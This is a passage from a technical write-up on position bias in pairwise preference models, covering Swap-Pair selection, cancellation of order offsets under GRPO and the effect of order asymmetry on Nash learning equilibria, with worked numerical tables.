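The one-order method scored 47.7%, the two-order vote 56.1% and Swap-Pair 64.2%. Swap-Pair led the one-order method by 16.4 points, calculated from unrounded scores, with an interval from 11.0 to 22.0. About 1.5 points of this lead come from a rule that Swap-Pair uses only for selection, which drops an image if some rival beats both that image and every image that image beats.

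The 16.4-point gap in selection is a share of the possible improvement, while the 3.84-point gap in training is a difference in win rates, so their sizes can't be compared directly. A better comparison is how much of each gap the two-order vote closed, which was about half in selection but only about a sixth in training. Selection uses each group once, so an error caused by position can't average out over later steps.

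Before training, the one-order and Swap-Pair rewards ranked the images similarly, with a correlation of 0.84, but they agreed on the best image in only 56% of groups. When the researchers reordered the eight images in each group, the one-order method changed its pick in 48.4% of groups, while Swap-Pair always picked the same image.

Selecting an image by comparing pairs in both orders can take fewer calls than comparing every pair in one order. A version of Swap-Pair that stops once it has established the winner averaged 24.3 calls per group, compared with 28 for the one-order method. Training can't use this shortcut because it requires a reward for every image.

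### When an order offset cancels

*Auto-Rubric as Reward* warns that a judge whose accuracy collapses when the two responses are swapped gives a "spurious reward signal". Some ways of arranging the comparisons remove part of that signal without running the judge on each pair a second time.

Suppose a policy writes several responses to a prompt, and the preference model compares each of them with the same opponent, for example a response from an older model. If the policy's response comes first every time and the reward is the log-odds, response i gets

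rᵢ = cᵢ + oᵢ

If presentation order adds the same amount to every reward in a group, it adds that amount to the group mean too, so GRPO removes it by subtracting the mean. This works even if the amount depends on the prompt or the opponent, because the whole group shares both.

Subtracting the group mean cancels the order part exactly only when the rewards are log-odds. As an example, the table uses three responses whose content parts against the opponent are −1, 0.5 and 1. It shows their rewards after subtracting the group mean, with no order part and with an order part of 2.

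| Reward | No order part | Order part of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −1.17, 0.33, 0.83 | −1.17, 0.33, 0.83 |
| Probability of winning | −0.27, 0.08, 0.19 | −0.14, 0.05, 0.08 |
| 1 for a win, 0 for a loss | −0.67, 0.33, 0.33 | 0, 0, 0 |

Probabilities keep the responses in the right order but shrink the differences between them near the top of the scale. GRPO's usual division by the group's standard deviation restores the overall spread but not the relative distances. With win-or-lose verdicts, all three responses win, so the policy learns nothing from the group.

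The offset also fails to cancel if responses in the same group appear in different positions. With an order part of 1, a response in the first position scores 2 log-odds higher than an equally good one in the second. This difference is noise if the positions are random, but the policy learns from the bias if they depend on a property of the response, such as its length.

An order part that depends on the response is harder to remove. If the policy's response always comes first, anything that raises oᵢ raises the reward, and subtracting the group mean doesn't correct this. If the response comes second, its reward is cᵢ − oᵢ, so raising oᵢ lowers the reward. When the policy's response comes first on half the prompts and second on the other half, the gains and losses from raising oᵢ roughly cancel.

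The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a design of this sort, used to train the language model Beam. A generative reward model compares each answer with an anchor response and returns one of five levels, from strongly disfavoured to strongly favoured. For each prompt, Beam's developers fix whether the policy's answer or the anchor comes first, so that position bias cancels within the group. With only five levels, a large bias could still push several answers into the top or bottom level and hide the differences between them. The developers also tried rewards based on preference logits, but these came close to the maximum even when answers barely differed in quality. Beam's results reflect its whole training recipe, so they don't show how much fixing the order contributed.

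Rubric-ARM's developers randomise the order of responses when they collect rewards. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* argues that this further reduces position bias in policy training. Random order stops the policy from gaining by exploiting one position, but if the order varies within a group, it adds noise that Beam's design avoids. The paper's swap tests measure the reward model's stability, not the effect of random ordering on the policy.

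### What Nash learning assumes

In Nash learning from human feedback, the method of Munos and colleagues, two competing policies each generate a response to the same prompt. Each is trained to maximise the probability that the preference model prefers its response to the other's. The aim is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither policy can raise this probability by changing on its own.

The game is attractive partly because it can preserve minority preferences. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that the resulting policy gives more than one response exactly when no single response beats each of the others by majority.

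Order symmetry is what makes the two sides of the game interchangeable. Write π(y) for the probability that a policy π gives response y, and P(y, y′) for the probability that y beats y′. The win rate of π against another policy π′ is

W(π, π′) = Σ π(y) π′(y′) P(y, y′)

where the sum runs over all pairs of responses. Adding the opponent's win rate gives

W(π, π′) + W(π′, π) = Σ π(y) π′(y′) [P(y, y′) + P(y′, y)] = 1

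because order symmetry makes the bracket equal to 1 for every pair. The game is therefore constant-sum, meaning that one policy's gain is always the other's loss. If the two policies are the same, the equation becomes 2W(π, π) = 1, so every policy has a win rate of one half against itself.

It follows that some policy wins at least half the time against every opponent. Von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem shows that the highest win rate one player can guarantee equals the lowest win rate the other can hold that player to. Either player can get one half by copying the other's policy, so this value must be one half. Both players can use the same equilibrium policy, so a developer needs to train only one policy.

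Theoretical papers differ in how openly they assume that the probability that A is better and the probability that B is better sum to 1. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) lists this as a formal assumption about people's true preferences. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (2025) describes it as clear. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, derive it from the fact that the preference model outputs probabilities. That reasoning works for the true probabilities, which describe the same comparison, but not for a joint model's outputs for the two orders.

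### A game with position bias

The table gives an invented preference model's probability that the response in first place wins.

| Response in first place | Against A in second place | Against B in second place |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.80 |

The first player should choose B, which raises its chance of winning from 0.60 to 0.65 if the second player chooses A, and from 0.75 to 0.80 if the second player chooses B. The second player should choose A, which lowers the first player's chance of winning whether the first player chooses A or B. At the equilibrium, the first player gives B, the second gives A, and B wins 65% of the time. The two players no longer share a policy. A policy that always gives B wins 80% of the time against itself when its response comes first.

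Yet the same model favors A when its probabilities are averaged over both orders, which gives A a win probability of ½(0.75 + 1 − 0.65) = 0.55. In the averaged game, both players choose A and each wins half the time.

B scores well in first place because it gains more than A from being there. The order part is 0.41 for two copies of A, 0.86 for A and B, and 1.39 for two copies of B. A constant order part would not have caused this mistake, because if the responses form a ranking, adding the same number to every score leaves the top response as the best choice in either place.

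When preferences form a cycle, even a constant offset can change the equilibrium. Suppose the content part of the score is 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C, and 3 for C over A. Without position bias, both players should give A, B and C about 25%, 50% and 25% of the time. If first place adds 1 to every score, the player in first place should give them 19%, 51% and 30% of the time, and the other player 30%, 51% and 19%.

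A penalty usually keeps each policy close to a reference policy. Horwitz and colleagues write the equilibrium as two equations, one for each player. In each, the policy's log-odds for one response over another equal the reference policy's log-odds plus 1/β times the difference between the two responses' win rates, where β is the strength of the penalty. Under order symmetry, the two equations reduce to one.

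In the invented game, the two players have different policies. If β is 0.1 and the reference policy gives A and B equally often, the player whose response comes first gives B 62% of the time, because B's win rate is 0.05 higher in that position, which makes the log-odds of B 0.05/0.1 = 0.5. The player whose response comes second gives A 82% of the time. If the win rates are averaged over both orders, both players give A 62% of the time. An algorithm that trains one policy against itself, always with the learner's response first, would therefore favor B, the worse response.

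In the training algorithm of Munos and colleagues, the learning policy's response is the first argument of the preference model, the opponent's is the second, and the update uses the model's probability minus one half. Subtracting one half is harmless even if the preference model is biased, because subtracting any constant leaves the average update unchanged. Order bias can bias the update if it varies with the response.

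Scoring both orders removes this risk, as does using a preference model that is order-symmetric by construction, such as the General Preference Model. A developer can also randomize which response comes first in each comparison. The average reward is then the same as with probability averaging, so the game is again constant-sum on average. Randomizing needs only one pass per comparison, but the individual rewards are noisier.
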